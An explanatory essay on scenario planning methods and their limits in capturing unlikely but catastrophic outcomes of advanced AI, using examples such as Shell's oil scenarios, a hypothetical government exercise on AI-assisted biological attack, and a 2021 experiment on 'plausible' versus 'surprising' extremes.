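# Can a small set of scenarios cover the catastrophic outcomes of advanced AI?

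## What scenario planning is and what it would mean to cover a tail

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for an uncertain future. A group writes a few different stories, usually four, about how that future could unfold, and then asks how an organisation would fare in each. Armies, companies and governments have used it since the middle of the twentieth century. Governments and research groups now apply it, or similar methods, to advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the harm that people fear from AI would come from outcomes they consider unlikely, such as an AI system escaping human control or someone engineering a pandemic with a model's help. Whether a few scenarios can cover such outcomes depends on what the scenarios are for and what "cover" means.

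A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, with an end state and the chain of causes leading to it. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) gathers 77 definitions from the planning literature and counts the words in them. The recurring vocabulary is fairly uniform and describes a scenario as a plausible, self-consistent story about the future that concerns forces outside the planners' control and belongs to a set of meaningfully different stories. *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* (Wright and Goodwin) divides each story into an end state in a stated year, an interpretation of current events, and a causal account of how those events lead to the end state.

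A scenario differs from a forecast, which claims that something will happen. "Oil will cost $40 a barrel in 1995" is a forecast, and it will turn out to be right or wrong. Planners can use a scenario in which oil reaches $40 without claiming that it will, alongside another in which oil stays at $20.

### From nuclear war to the oil market

Scenario planning has two founding figures, Herman Kahn and Pierre Wack. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, from 1948 to 1961, according to Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*. He wrote hypothetical accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and escalate. In the account Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested calling them scenarios, a film-industry term that "screenplay" had replaced, and Kahn liked the name because it suggested storytelling more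 than forecasting. Wack took up Kahn's approach at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell and led planning there from 1971.

Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that since 1965 Shell's planning system had projected the business six years ahead, from the well to the petrol station, on the unspoken assumption that growth would continue. Forecasts are often right, he argues, and managers come to rely on them, but they fail at turning points, when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts had US output growing by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%. Wack doubted that better technique would solve this and thought managers would have to accept uncertainty and reason with it.

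Wack's team built its first scenarios at Shell's French subsidiary by crossing two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. The four resulting scenarios gave managers nothing to act on. Four more, made for the whole group in 1971, had the same problem, although they were internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures. The planners then studied the actors in the oil market country by country and noticed that no producer had both large reserves and a large need for the money, so none had a reason to keep pumping at the rate that Western growth would require. In September 1972, about a year before the oil embargo of autumn 1973, they showed top management six scenarios in two families. Three had an oil-supply disruption and a steep rise in price. The other three spelled out what would have to happen for business to go on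 as usual, and one of these required so much luck that the planners nicknamed it "three miracles".

Scenario planners have retold this story ever since. Shell's experience is decent evidence that scenarios can correct a mistaken expectation, but it provides little evidence about whether they include an outcome that well-informed analysts would themselves put at one in a hundred. Shell's planners did not regard the oil shock as improbable. In 1972 they considered the disruption family the most likely outcome, and by 1973 they treated a rapid price rise as certain and were unsure only of its date and size. Only managers who expected a single future thought the shock unlikely. Wack also estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios in the months after the presentations.

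Because of what Wack learned about managers from the episode, the planners stopped trying to produce a document they could be proud of later and tried to change how decision makers saw the world. The method that grew out of this practice is called intuitive logics. A group reasons from causes to a few plausible, consistent stories, normally without attaching probabilities. Crawford contrasts it with the French school, *la prospective*, which works from preferred futures, and with techniques that modify statistical trends and use probabilities. Few users now give the method the years of analysis that Shell did. strategy+business reports the complaint that it has shrunk to a three- or four-day workshop, after which people return to business as usual.

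### Few, plausible and internally consistent

Intuitive-logics practitioners require that a set of scenarios be small and that each scenario be plausible and internally consistent, meaning that its parts could occur together.

The arguments for a small set are that readers can absorb it more easily and planners can produce it in less time. Looking back on the 1972 set, Wack judged that "six are far too many". In a sequel published the same year, Wack (1985) describes hearing a well-known futurist present another set of six, which he found beautifully written but "impenetrable". Crawford lists having too many scenarios among the reasons why exercises fail, since the overload of information leaves an organisation doing nothing. Wack's French team found that working out four scenarios in the detail of a normal plan would almost quadruple its workload.

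Many practitioners settle on four scenarios. The usual reason, given in McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios*, is that people shown three pick the middle one, which turns the exercise back into a forecast with a margin on either side. A set of four has no middle, so people have to work out which way they lean. Two are too few unless a single large question dominates the situation. According to a handbook excerpted by Business901, Shell tried sets of four, three and two and concluded that four encourage divergent thinking. These rules of thumb come from people who run such exercises, and they aren't based on how many different things could happen.

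Scenario planning uses plausibility where other methods use probability. Participants include an outcome if they can see how it could come about from what they know. Spaniol and Rowland explain that a reader who cannot suspend disbelief will not think a story through, so an implausible scenario is no use for planning. Wack adds a tactical reason, which is that managers who don't recognise their own outlook in any of the scenarios will feel threatened and reject the whole exercise. He therefore considered it essential to include a "surprise-free" scenario, built on the views of the future that most managers already share, even though such futures rarely come to pass.

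However, plausibility depends on who judges it. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, summarise a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team picked from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that allowed for commercial and international spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept to the traditional assumptions. The rejected scenarios still did some good, as the centre later took up partnerships like those they described. But the plausibility test had at first screened out commercial human spaceflight, and a private company has been carrying NASA astronauts into orbit since 2020.

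Consistency guards against a subtler mistake, which is combining events that are each believable but very unlikely to happen together. Wack's three-miracles scenario is the classic example. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves that the scenario required from it. If there had been only three such provinces and their outcomes had been independent, the chance of success in all of them would have been 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. A consistency check makes planners look at the combination, but it can't make a scenario useful, as the 1971 set had already shown.

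### Deep uncertainty and the weight of a tail

Uncertainty alone is not a reason to use scenarios. An insurer does not know which houses will burn next year, but it knows roughly how many and can set premiums accordingly. Wright and Goodwin point out that ordinary decision theory works well even when outcomes vary enormously, as long as the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Decision theory is harder to rely on when nobody can produce such probabilities, or when nobody can check them because the events are rare, unique or unprecedented.

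Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model of how things work, or even the list of possible outcomes. The mildest form is lacking only the probabilities. Crawford describes situations where planners can name the key factors but have no definitive model of how they will combine. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, also include "unknown unknowns", events that nobody has listed. Advanced AI arguably involves all of these.

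A tail outcome is one that people judge unlikely but whose harm is large enough to weigh heavily in the decision. The term refers to the thin end of a probability distribution, where the extreme outcomes lie. The standard way to weigh such an outcome is expected loss, which multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a project has a 99% chance of losing 1 unit and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units. The ordinary case contributes 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 to the expected loss, and the tail contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A planner who prepares only for the ordinary case therefore covers about 9% of the expected loss, even though that case is 99% likely.

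The sum also depends heavily on the probability of the disaster, which is the hardest figure to check. If the true probability is 0.1%, the tail contributes 1, about as much as the ordinary case. If it is 5%, the tail contributes 50. Without a record of similar events, it is hard to tell which figure is right, and Wright and Goodwin warn that people tend to treat such events as if their probability were zero, often without noticing.

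Banks did something similar before the 2008 financial crisis. According to McKinsey's article, their risk models projected what would happen 99% of the time and so gave false comfort about the remaining 1%. Scenario sets can give the same false comfort. In 2001, one investment bank took a 5% fall in revenue as its worst case, but the downturn that followed was much deeper. Managers who see a range of scenarios also tend to choose the one or two nearest to present conditions, according to the same article. They dismiss the extremes because these "won't happen" or because normal expectations would no longer hold if they did.

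### Risk as a list of scenarios

Engineers who study rare disasters use the word "scenario" too, in a different sense. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote with nuclear reactors in mind. For them a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the entire list:

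*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*.

They insisted on the list because a single figure leaves out too much. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives probability times consequence as an often-used definition, and McKinsey's article relies on it. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading. A certain loss of 10 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 have the same expected loss, but a firm with reserves of 500 would survive the first and may not survive the second. They preferred to keep the whole curve, which gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Risk analysts still work this way. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, cites the 1981 paper for the practice of computing both the probability and the consequences of each failure scenario.

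Critics of an official reactor safety study had objected that any such list is finite while reality is not, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point, but noted that it counts equally against every alternative to building reactors. They proposed adding one more line, *N* + 1, called "other", for every scenario not already on the list. This makes the list logically complete, and the analyst has to give the last line a probability like any other. There is always some evidence to go on, since nothing in the "other" category has happened yet, or it would have its own line. The analyst can then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how much weight to give that record.

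An accident-free record is more reassuring the longer it is. If a kind of accident happens on average once in a thousand years of operation, there is about a 99% chance of seeing none in ten years, so a clean decade offers hardly any reassurance. Three thousand reactor-years without one would be much more reassuring, because the chance of that is only about 5%. Advanced AI has a short history, and the systems change so fast that last year's experience may not apply to this year's models. The "other" line also needs a figure for damage. Kaplan and Garrick explain how to estimate how often the unlisted events occur, but offer no comparable procedure for estimating how bad they would be.

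Intuitive logics usually has no such line, partly because the two fields mean different things by a scenario. Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios are categories that must not overlap. "Pipe break", for example, includes breaks of every kind and size. Together, such categories can cover everything that might happen. An intuitive-logics scenario is a single story, with particular events in a particular order, and planners do not claim that their four stories together cover every possible future.

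### Three meanings of "cover"

A scenario set can cover the catastrophic outcomes of AI in three different senses, and it can do well in one sense and badly in another.

Probability coverage is the share of total probability that falls on futures the set describes. In the example of the two losses, a set containing only the ordinary case would have 99% probability coverage.

A set of scenarios has type coverage if it includes at least one scenario for every kind of catastrophe. For AI, the kinds are broad threat classes, such as loss of control, AI-assisted biological attack, AI-assisted cyberattack and extreme concentration of power. Whether a set has type coverage depends partly on how finely one divides these classes. A set with one engineered pandemic covers biological attack as a class but may still leave out most of the ways such an attack could go.

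When people use a set of scenarios to make a plan, the set has plan coverage if a plan that works in every scenario would also work in the catastrophes outside the set.

Suppose a family lists a power cut, a burst pipe and a gas leak as the things that could go wrong at home. Together with the years in which nothing happens, these may account for 99 years in a hundred, so probability coverage is high. Type coverage fails because the list omits house fires. But the family has prepared for a gas leak by practising getting everyone into the street in two minutes. That drill would also get them out of most fires, so their plan covers fires even though their list doesn't. Their neighbours list every kind of mishap, including fire. But the fire they pictured was a pan alight on the stove, so they bought a fire blanket, which would be no use if the staircase caught fire.

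Practitioners of intuitive logics seldom claim probability coverage. They mostly leave probabilities out, a choice that other planners dispute. Some care about covering types of event. McKinsey's article advises checking that a set includes something comparable to the extreme events of the past 30 or 40 years, and keeping the most severe possibilities on a watch list. It also says that companies cannot build every possible event into their scenarios. The usual claim is closer to plan coverage. In Wright and Goodwin's account, the last step is to test how robust an organisation's strategies are in each scenario, and Wright and colleagues describe as an ideal a strategy meant to perform acceptably "whatever the future may bring". However, passing tests against four scenarios does not by itself show that a strategy will perform acceptably in any future.

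Often the claim is even more modest. Chermack and colleagues, who include some of the field's leading practitioners, credit scenario planning with better strategic conversations, learning, flexibility and resilience, and say they are not trying to predict the future. A 2013 Harvard Business Review history of scenario planning at Shell likewise says that the work was never really about predicting the future. People who only receive the finished scenarios may take more from them than their writers intended. McKinsey's article warns that an organisation that sorts the world into four boxes can convince itself that only four kinds of outcome are possible.

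## From many driving forces to two axes and their extremes

The four boxes come from a fairly fixed procedure. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) sets out its eight stages, following a textbook by George Cairns and George Wright, and describes the two-by-two matrix version as the standard method in many fields. A group starts with dozens of uncertain factors, sometimes more than a hundred, and ends with two axes. The process can leave out a catastrophe at several points along the way.

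### The eight stages, with an AI example

The group first chooses a focal issue and a horizon year. Suppose a government's security department asks how advanced AI could endanger the country's population by 2035. The group will later judge every factor by its effect on this issue, so the wording matters. For example, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is about jobs in 2030, so an engineered pandemic would enter that exercise only through its effect on employment.

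At the second stage, participants write down driving forces, first alone and then together. The slides of Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*, include sticky notes from one such session, with numbers as high as 124. One note is about how fast IT systems become obsolete, and another about how far local officials will cooperate. For AI, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, drew up a list of 25 factors for a set of scenarios that it finished in 2025. They include:

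- whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster
- whether the US and Chinese governments have launched huge rival AI projects
- whether anyone has published the weights of a very large model (the learned numbers that make it work), so that others can run and alter it
- whether safeguards can prevent misuse on the scale of a million deaths.

A force that nobody writes down at the start is unlikely to enter the scenarios later. Wright and Goodwin cite Frances O'Brien, who observed that participants regularly stress exchange rates, interest rates and whatever is in the news, and called this habit "future myopia". An AI exercise held the week after a big hack, for example, would probably produce many notes about hacking. Wright and Goodwin also cite a study of Scottish textile producers who saw other Scottish firms as their main competitors, although the serious threat came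 from abroad.

The third stage is to join the notes with arrows from cause to effect until they form clusters, each leading to one result. People can keep only a few ideas in mind at once, as Wright and colleagues point out in their 2019 review, so without help they struggle to work out how a large number of forces will interact. In a cluster about Covid, the strength of vaccine immunity and the easing of quarantine rules affect the number of cases, which affects hospital admissions and then deaths. At this stage the arrows show only what affects what, and deaths could still go up or down.

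The security department could sort some of the Centre's factors into three clusters. The Centre's notes already describe many of the causal links between factors. For instance, the Centre reasons that poor security at AI companies makes leaks of powerful models more likely, and that freely available models make large-scale misuse more likely.

| Cluster | Driving forces | One extreme in 2035 | The other extreme |
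|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research | Supply of chips and training data; reliability of AI agents; automation of research | Progress has stalled for lack of chips and data | AI does most AI research, and each generation speeds up the next |
| Great-power relations | Size of the US lead over China; state AI projects; prospects for a treaty | The US, China and at least 18 other countries have a binding agreement | The US and China are in an all-out race |
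| Access to dangerous capabilities | Security at AI companies; release of model weights; safeguards against misuse | Only vetted users can get help with dangerous biology | Anyone can run a model that helps to make pathogens |

The last two columns come from the fourth stage, where the group gives each cluster two contrasting outcomes. In their textbook, Cairns and Wright ask for "the two most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes. In their slides, Wright, Bradfield and Cairns ask for "highly plausible" outcomes, which is a tighter limit. After this stage, the group usually doesn't consider anything beyond the chosen extremes. Wright and Goodwin give the example of scenarios with economic growth from −1% to 4%, and ask how anyone can be sure that this is the complete range.

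At the fifth stage, the group ranks the clusters by their impact on the focal issue and by how uncertain their outcomes are, which participants can do on a chart of impact against predictability. They keep the two clusters that best combine high impact with low predictability. Suppose the department picks great-power relations and the pace of AI research. Its members agree that a biological attack would be terrible, but most expect the companies' safeguards to hold, so they mark access to dangerous capabilities as fairly predictable.

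Ranking by uncertainty tends to place unlikely but severe outcomes too low. Say the department gives a US–China race a 50% chance and 100 units of harm, and a mass-casualty biological attack a 2% chance and 10,000 units. The expected loss is 50 units from the race and 200 from the attack. But the race ranks as more uncertain, because the group is 98% sure that the attack won't happen. The attack would be the more uncertain of the two if measured by the spread of possible harm, but people placing sticky notes on a chart don't usually make that calculation. A group that notices the problem can compensate by giving impact more weight.

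In the sixth stage, the group crosses the two chosen clusters in a two-by-two matrix. The department's four boxes are rapid progress during a race, rapid progress under a treaty, stalled progress during a race and stalled progress under a treaty. The group then lists descriptors for each box, which are short notes on what that world is like. Under rapid progress during a race, these might include governments taking over the leading AI companies and engineers skipping safety tests. In the eighth and last stage, sub-groups turn each list into a story that puts events in order and explains why they happen.

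### The attack that depends on a third cluster

A small group might get hold of a capable model, strip out its safeguards and use it to make and release a pathogen. Whether it could do this depends mainly on the access cluster, which the department dropped. A race between the great powers might make the attack more likely, if companies neglected security. But the attack could also happen under a treaty, or after progress had stalled, if a dangerous model was already in circulation. So it is possible in at least three of the four boxes, but the matrix doesn't include it in any of them.

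A sub-group may still include the attack in its scenario, since Wright and Goodwin note that storylines also draw on uncertainties that the participants ranked lower. But this would depend on someone in the sub-group thinking of it, and the attack might appear in only one of the four scenarios, leaving the department with a single scenario against which to test its vaccine stockpile. If the department had chosen the pace of research and access to dangerous capabilities as its axes, anyone could get help with a pathogen in two of the four scenarios, but the arms race might have been left out.

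Wright and Goodwin make this criticism in general terms. They argue that if the group had built its matrix on other uncertainties, it might have arrived at "quite different scenarios", so the procedure itself may restrict how diverse the scenarios are. The Centre for Future Generations narrowed its 25 factors to nine core ones, which can still be paired in 36 ways, each giving a different matrix.

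The narrowing is also hard to reconcile with a standard that some of the method's supporters set for it. Wright and colleagues hold that a method for tangled social problems should break them into parts without excluding any. They also adopt as a principle the systems thinker C. West Churchman's view that taming only part of such a problem is morally wrong.

Real AI matrices depend just as much on their axes. The World Economic Forum crosses the pace of AI progress, exponential or incremental, with the share of workers who have the skills to use AI. Its four scenarios are Supercharged Progress, The Age of Displacement, Co-Pilot Economy and Stalled Progress. Neither axis concerns misuse or loss of control, although the first scenario includes "looming AGI risks" (risks from artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can) as a drag on investors' confidence. Leaving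 these out of the axes is reasonable in a report on jobs, but treating the scenarios as the four possible futures of AI would be badly misleading.

The OECD (2024) built a matrix for the global governance of AI, with safety and responsibility on one axis and inclusion and access on the other. Because governments can pursue or neglect each of these goals, one corner is an ideal future, another is the worst case, and the other two each sacrifice one goal to the other. Intuitive-logics planners normally avoid sorting futures into good and bad, but doing so guarantees that the set includes a bad outcome. However, a world that is neither safe nor inclusive could suffer many different catastrophes, and the axes don't help planners choose among them.

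Even planners of the same school don't all interpret the matrix in the same way. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, contrast two interpretations, each with advantages and drawbacks. Other groups don't use two axes. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, starts from six critical uncertainties, and the Centre for Future Generations chose a technique that could handle all nine of its core factors. Readers may still reduce such sets to two axes. Wolf (2025), in *Advanced AI Futures*, describes the Centre's scenarios as based on two variables, the pace of AI progress and how widely the power to develop it is spread.

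### Causes nobody can see yet

An intuitive-logics group reasons forward from the present, one cause at a time. Wright and Goodwin therefore argue that an event with no causal link to the present can't be part of a scenario. In exercises one of them ran at a large company in the British defence sector, participants sometimes proposed a meteor strike or an alien invasion. Nothing in today's politics or economy leads to a meteor strike, so the method excludes it, however much damage it would do.

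People build and run AI systems, so an AI catastrophe will always have some chain of causes, but planners may not be able to see it beforehand. Wright and Goodwin think this is normal for disasters. Journalists analysed the causes of the attacks of 11 September 2001 in detail afterwards, but had hardly covered the likelihood of such attacks in the United States before. An accident caused by two companies' AI systems reacting to each other unexpectedly would be just as hard to trace in advance. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns call forward reasoning "downhill thinking" because it is easy and follows familiar patterns from the past and the news. They expect the resulting scenarios to be "plausible but not very surprising". One proposed remedy is to start from an extreme outcome and work backward to its causes.

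The arrows may also capture only one sort of cause. In *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis*, Derbyshire and Wright (2017) argue that practitioners concentrate on what Aristotle called efficient causes, which set a change in motion. His other causes were what something is made of, how it is arranged and what it is for. A group that thinks only of triggers will ask who might launch a cyberattack, but may never ask how many hospitals and power stations run the same vulnerable software.

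Wright and Goodwin add that any one detailed scenario is almost certain not to happen, since it needs many uncertainties to turn out in one particular way. If the department writes a story about a treaty signed in 2031 after a blackout, the story is therefore useful only as a stand-in for other treaties and other accidents. The group has to decide how different those can be before the story no longer applies.

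### Outsiders, further rounds and contrast

Practitioners know about most of these problems and have ways to deal with them. The best known is to invite what they call "remarkable people", often from outside the organisation, who hold unusual and conflicting views on the main uncertainties. In the department's workshop, a biologist who had watched a model help a student with a difficult experiment might have objected when the others marked access to dangerous capabilities as predictable. Groups also research between workshops and revise their work over several rounds, as Shell did.

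The choice of axes is part of the case for this method. The two clusters are both important and uncertain, and the group pushes each to opposite extremes, so every story is more extreme than the others in some respect. This stretches people's thinking much more than four versions of the same expected future would. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* adds that the technique is fast, flexible and suited to diverse groups. Having several stories can also keep planners from becoming too confident in any one.

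Outsiders do sometimes change the result. The Centre for Future Generations consulted 20 experts, including biosecurity specialists on biological weapons developed with AI. Its staff had assumed that a state-backed arms race would end in open conflict. After feedback that the powers might instead settle into a long stand-off, the Centre wrote both endings. This was useful, but a smaller change than adding a kind of catastrophe that nobody had listed.

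There is little evidence on how often outsiders manage that. Wright and Goodwin call the use of outsiders' insights "unstructured and unevaluated", and know of no empirical evidence that research between workshops helps. Outsiders can have fixed ideas too. Philip Tetlock studied about 28,000 predictions by some 280 experts on politics and economics, and found the experts less willing than non-experts to change their views when the evidence went against them. An outsider's idea also has to seem plausible to everyone else in the room, and the first scenarios at NASA's Johnson Space Center failed because they didn't.

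### Testing the word "plausible"

Supporters of plausibility say it lets in more outcomes than probability does. Derbyshire and colleagues doubt this. They cite research in which people judged a claim plausible when it fitted what they already knew, and a study in which scenario participants looked explicitly to past experience. If plausibility works this way, people are less likely to judge an unprecedented catastrophe plausible. Derbyshire and colleagues also think it isn't enough to keep a line for "other" outcomes, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed, because people can know a list is incomplete and still be surprised by what is missing.

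They tested one step of the method, the choice of extremes at the fourth stage. In September 2021 they recruited 264 native English speakers with degrees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After a short training session, each participant studied two clusters of driving forces, one leading to Covid deaths in England and the other to the median UK house price. One cluster was simple and the other complex, with more forces and arrows.

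Participants also saw the latest figures, 2,989 deaths in August 2021 and a median house price of £264,244. They then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for the house price in August 2022. Some had to give "probable" values, some "plausible" values and the rest "surprising" ones. With three prompts and two levels of complexity, the study had a 3 × 2 design. The main measure was the range, the gap between a person's high and low values. The table gives the average range for each combination, with the standard deviation (how much participants differed from one another) in brackets.

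| Prompt | Covid deaths, simple cluster | Covid deaths, complex cluster | House price, simple cluster | House price, complex cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 5,123 (9,052) | 5,172 (4,936) | £66,413 (£51,816) | £85,378 (£82,523) |
| Plausible | 4,032 (4,116) | 10,739 (21,118) | £100,123 (£93,898) | £82,857 (£70,177) |
| Surprising | 39,935 (124,269) | 10,120 (20,067) | £174,251 (£133,200) | £212,619 (£207,032) |

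The prompt clearly affected how wide the ranges were for house prices (F(2, 263) = 21.64, p < 0.001, partial η² = 0.14). Surprising ranges were wider than plausible ones (d = 0.66) and probable ones (d = 0.85). The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The prompt had a much weaker effect for Covid deaths (F(2, 263) = 3.98, p = 0.020, partial η² = 0.03). Surprising ranges were again wider than plausible ones (d = 0.29, p = 0.030) and probable ones (d = 0.33, p = 0.016). The complexity of the cluster made no significant difference in either case.

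The Covid averages are not very reliable. The "surprising" range was wider than the "plausible" one overall only because of the simple cluster, since with the complex cluster the "plausible" range was a little wider. The standard deviation for the simple cluster was three times the average, which suggests that a few people gave very large figures and most did not.

According to the abstract, probable and plausible values did not differ significantly. This holds for Covid deaths (p = 0.102), but the plausible range for house prices was slightly wider than the probable one (t(166) = 1.77, p = 0.039, d = 0.27). These p-values are consistent with one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests, which check both directions, would give about 0.08 for this house-price comparison and about 0.06 for surprising against plausible Covid deaths. By that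 stricter standard, the abstract is right about "plausible" and "probable", but only the house-price result supports "surprising" over "plausible". The researchers chose a sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed a small difference between "plausible" and "probable".

In a questionnaire at the end, participants rated how well 11 statements, such as "Likely to happen", fitted the word in their own instructions. Among those who had worked with "surprising", the answers fell into two groups, one for surprise and one that mixed plausibility with probability. The other participants' answers separated all three ideas reasonably well. So the abstract's claim that participants interpreted "probable" and "plausible" similarly is too strong.

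The participants were not experts in epidemics or housing, and each worked alone for about 20 minutes. In a real exercise, people who know the subject argue about the extremes, sometimes for days, and the group may make a bold estimate more moderate or a cautious one more extreme. Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They estimate that testing the whole method would require several hundred knowledgeable people in matched teams, which helps explain why hardly anyone runs such experiments.

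A planning group has little to lose by asking for surprising extremes, since this changes only one word of the prompt. But people who are told to give surprising numbers will give more extreme ones, and the researchers did not check whether the wider ranges were more likely to contain what later happened. The new prompt also widens the extremes only for clusters the group has already drawn. On the department's axis for great-power relations, for example, the extreme might change from an all-out race to a nuclear war.

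It could help the access cluster indirectly, because the group sets the extremes before it ranks the clusters. If the department had listed a pandemic with a million deaths as one extreme of that cluster, it might have rated the cluster's impact higher and kept the cluster. The experiment stopped before the ranking stage, so it provides no evidence on this.

### Shackle's theory of surprise

The idea of planning around surprise is much older than this experiment. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle developed potential surprise theory in the 1940s and 1950s as an alternative to probability. Derbyshire (2017) proposes it as the theory that scenario planning has lacked, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*. Shackle himself told Shell's chief economist, Michael Jefferson, that there was an "essential unity" between his own ideas and Shell's scenarios.

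One of Shackle's two main objections to probability was that it suits events that repeat, such as coin tosses. But some decisions change the circumstances in which people make them, so nobody can repeat them to see how often they turn out well. Shackle called these crucial decisions. Derbyshire gives Shell's decision to cut capacity before the oil crises of the 1970s as an example. Publishing the weights of a powerful AI model would be another crucial decision, since the company can't get them back.

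His other objection was that probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose a planner gives three outcomes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and then thinks of a fourth and gives it 10%. The first three probabilities now have to shrink, although the planner has learned nothing new about those outcomes. A category for "other" outcomes would avoid this if the planner had set aside at least 10% for it. Shackle thought that a planner who adds such a category is merely admitting that the list is incomplete. He proposed measuring disbelief instead, which has no fixed total, so a planner can find any number of outcomes entirely unsurprising at the same time.

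In Shackle's theory, the planner imagines outcomes of each strategy. For each outcome, the planner estimates the gain or loss and rates how surprising it would be if it happened and the world otherwise looked as it does today. The rating ranges from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for one that seems impossible. The planner then picks each strategy's "focus outcomes", the one gain and the one loss that stand out most given both their size and how surprising they would be. The planner chooses the strategy whose pair of focus outcomes offers the best trade-off, which depends on the planner's appetite for uncertainty.

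Suppose a government is deciding whether to let companies publish the weights of their most capable models. On a surprise scale from 0 to 10, officials rate a wave of online fraud 0, with a loss of 10 units, and an engineered pandemic 7, with a loss of 10,000. Shackle's theory doesn't specify how surprise weakens a loss, so this example reduces the loss in proportion to surprise, reaching zero at 10. The fraud then scores 10 × 1 = 10, and the pandemic scores 10,000 × 0.3 = 3,000. The pandemic becomes the focus loss, although a group that asked only whether it was plausible might have excluded it.

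Adopting the theory would therefore change scenario planning in three ways. A graded scale would replace the yes-or-no test of plausibility, so a very harmful outcome could stay in the discussion even if most people found it hard to believe. Planners could add new outcomes at any time without revising the old ones. They would also test each strategy against its own worst case, whereas the usual method tests every strategy against the same four worlds. This would help with plan coverage, since the outcome that ruins one strategy may be harmless to another.

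It would help less with type coverage. Suppose an official adds an AI-run attack on the power grid, with a surprise of 5 and a loss of 5,000, which gives a score of 2,500. The pandemic still scores 3,000 and remains the focus loss, so the verdict on publishing weights doesn't change, even though the policy now has two disastrous outcomes. A planner who added up expected losses would count both.

Most economists eventually preferred an approach based on personal probabilities, partly because Shackle would not engage with opponents. His theory is also hard to apply. To decide how surprising something would be, a person looks for obstacles to it, then for things that might remove those obstacles, and so on without end, and can easily overlook the one factor that matters. Shackle sensibly advised people to stay sceptical and keep looking, but that advice is hard to turn into a procedure.

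Derbyshire used Shackle's theory in 2017 to justify scenario planners' reliance on plausibility, whereas the 2025 experiment treats that reliance as a problem to be fixed with surprise. The experiment used surprise to prompt people to look for values they would not otherwise have given, while Shackle's scale is for rating outcomes that someone has already imagined, from that person's present point of view. Officials can't rate an AI failure they have never thought of, and if they consider one impossible, they give it the maximum surprise score and leave it out of the decision.

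## How published AI scenario sets were cut down from hundreds of combinations

A two-by-two matrix has room for only two clusters of driving forces, so the security department had to drop its third. Planners who want to keep more than two can use morphological analysis. They list several factors, give each a few possible values, form every combination of values, and strike out the combinations they think can't occur. Three published sets of AI scenarios came from versions of this procedure, which reduced 32 combinations to five scenarios, 512 to five, and about 15 million to four.

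### Every combination, then a check on pairs

Planners find the number of combinations by multiplying the number of values for each factor. The department's three clusters had two extremes each, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In four of these, anyone can run a model that helps to make pathogens, so the combinations include the attack that the matrix left out, at least for now. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and ten factors with three values each give 59,049.

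One way to avoid so many combinations is to study each factor separately. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, reports that Hua and Belfield did this in a paper on EU competition law, where their factors would have given 486 combinations. But the effect of one factor can depend on another. Someone might prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but prefer the earlier date if AI turns out to be easy to make safe, because the benefits would come sooner. A catastrophe may also require several conditions at once, and a planner who looks at each condition alone will miss it.

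Most planners therefore keep the combinations and check pairs of values for conflicts, which is much less work. Nine factors with two values each produce 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of values. Ruling out one pair removes all 128 combinations that contain it. Three values can conflict even when any two of them are compatible, so some groups also check triplets.

The result also depends on how badly a pair of conditions has to fit before the group strikes it out. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of which signs of a future civilisation could be visible from far away, scored pairs of economic, political and social conditions from 0 for no consistency to 3 for high consistency. An AI model supplied arguments, but people made the decisions. They kept only pairs that scored 2 or 3, which removed pairs with some consistency (a score of 1) and left three scenarios.

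Suppose the department does the same. It gives a 1 to the pairing of an all-out race with freely available dangerous models, because governments would probably lock such models away. It also gives a 1 to the pairing of very fast progress with freely available models, because companies would guard anything so valuable. All the other pairs score 2 or 3. If the department strikes out only the zeros, all eight combinations survive. If it strikes out the ones too, it removes three combinations that nobody had called impossible. Only one of the remaining five includes freely available dangerous models, and in that one AI progress has stalled and the great powers have a treaty.

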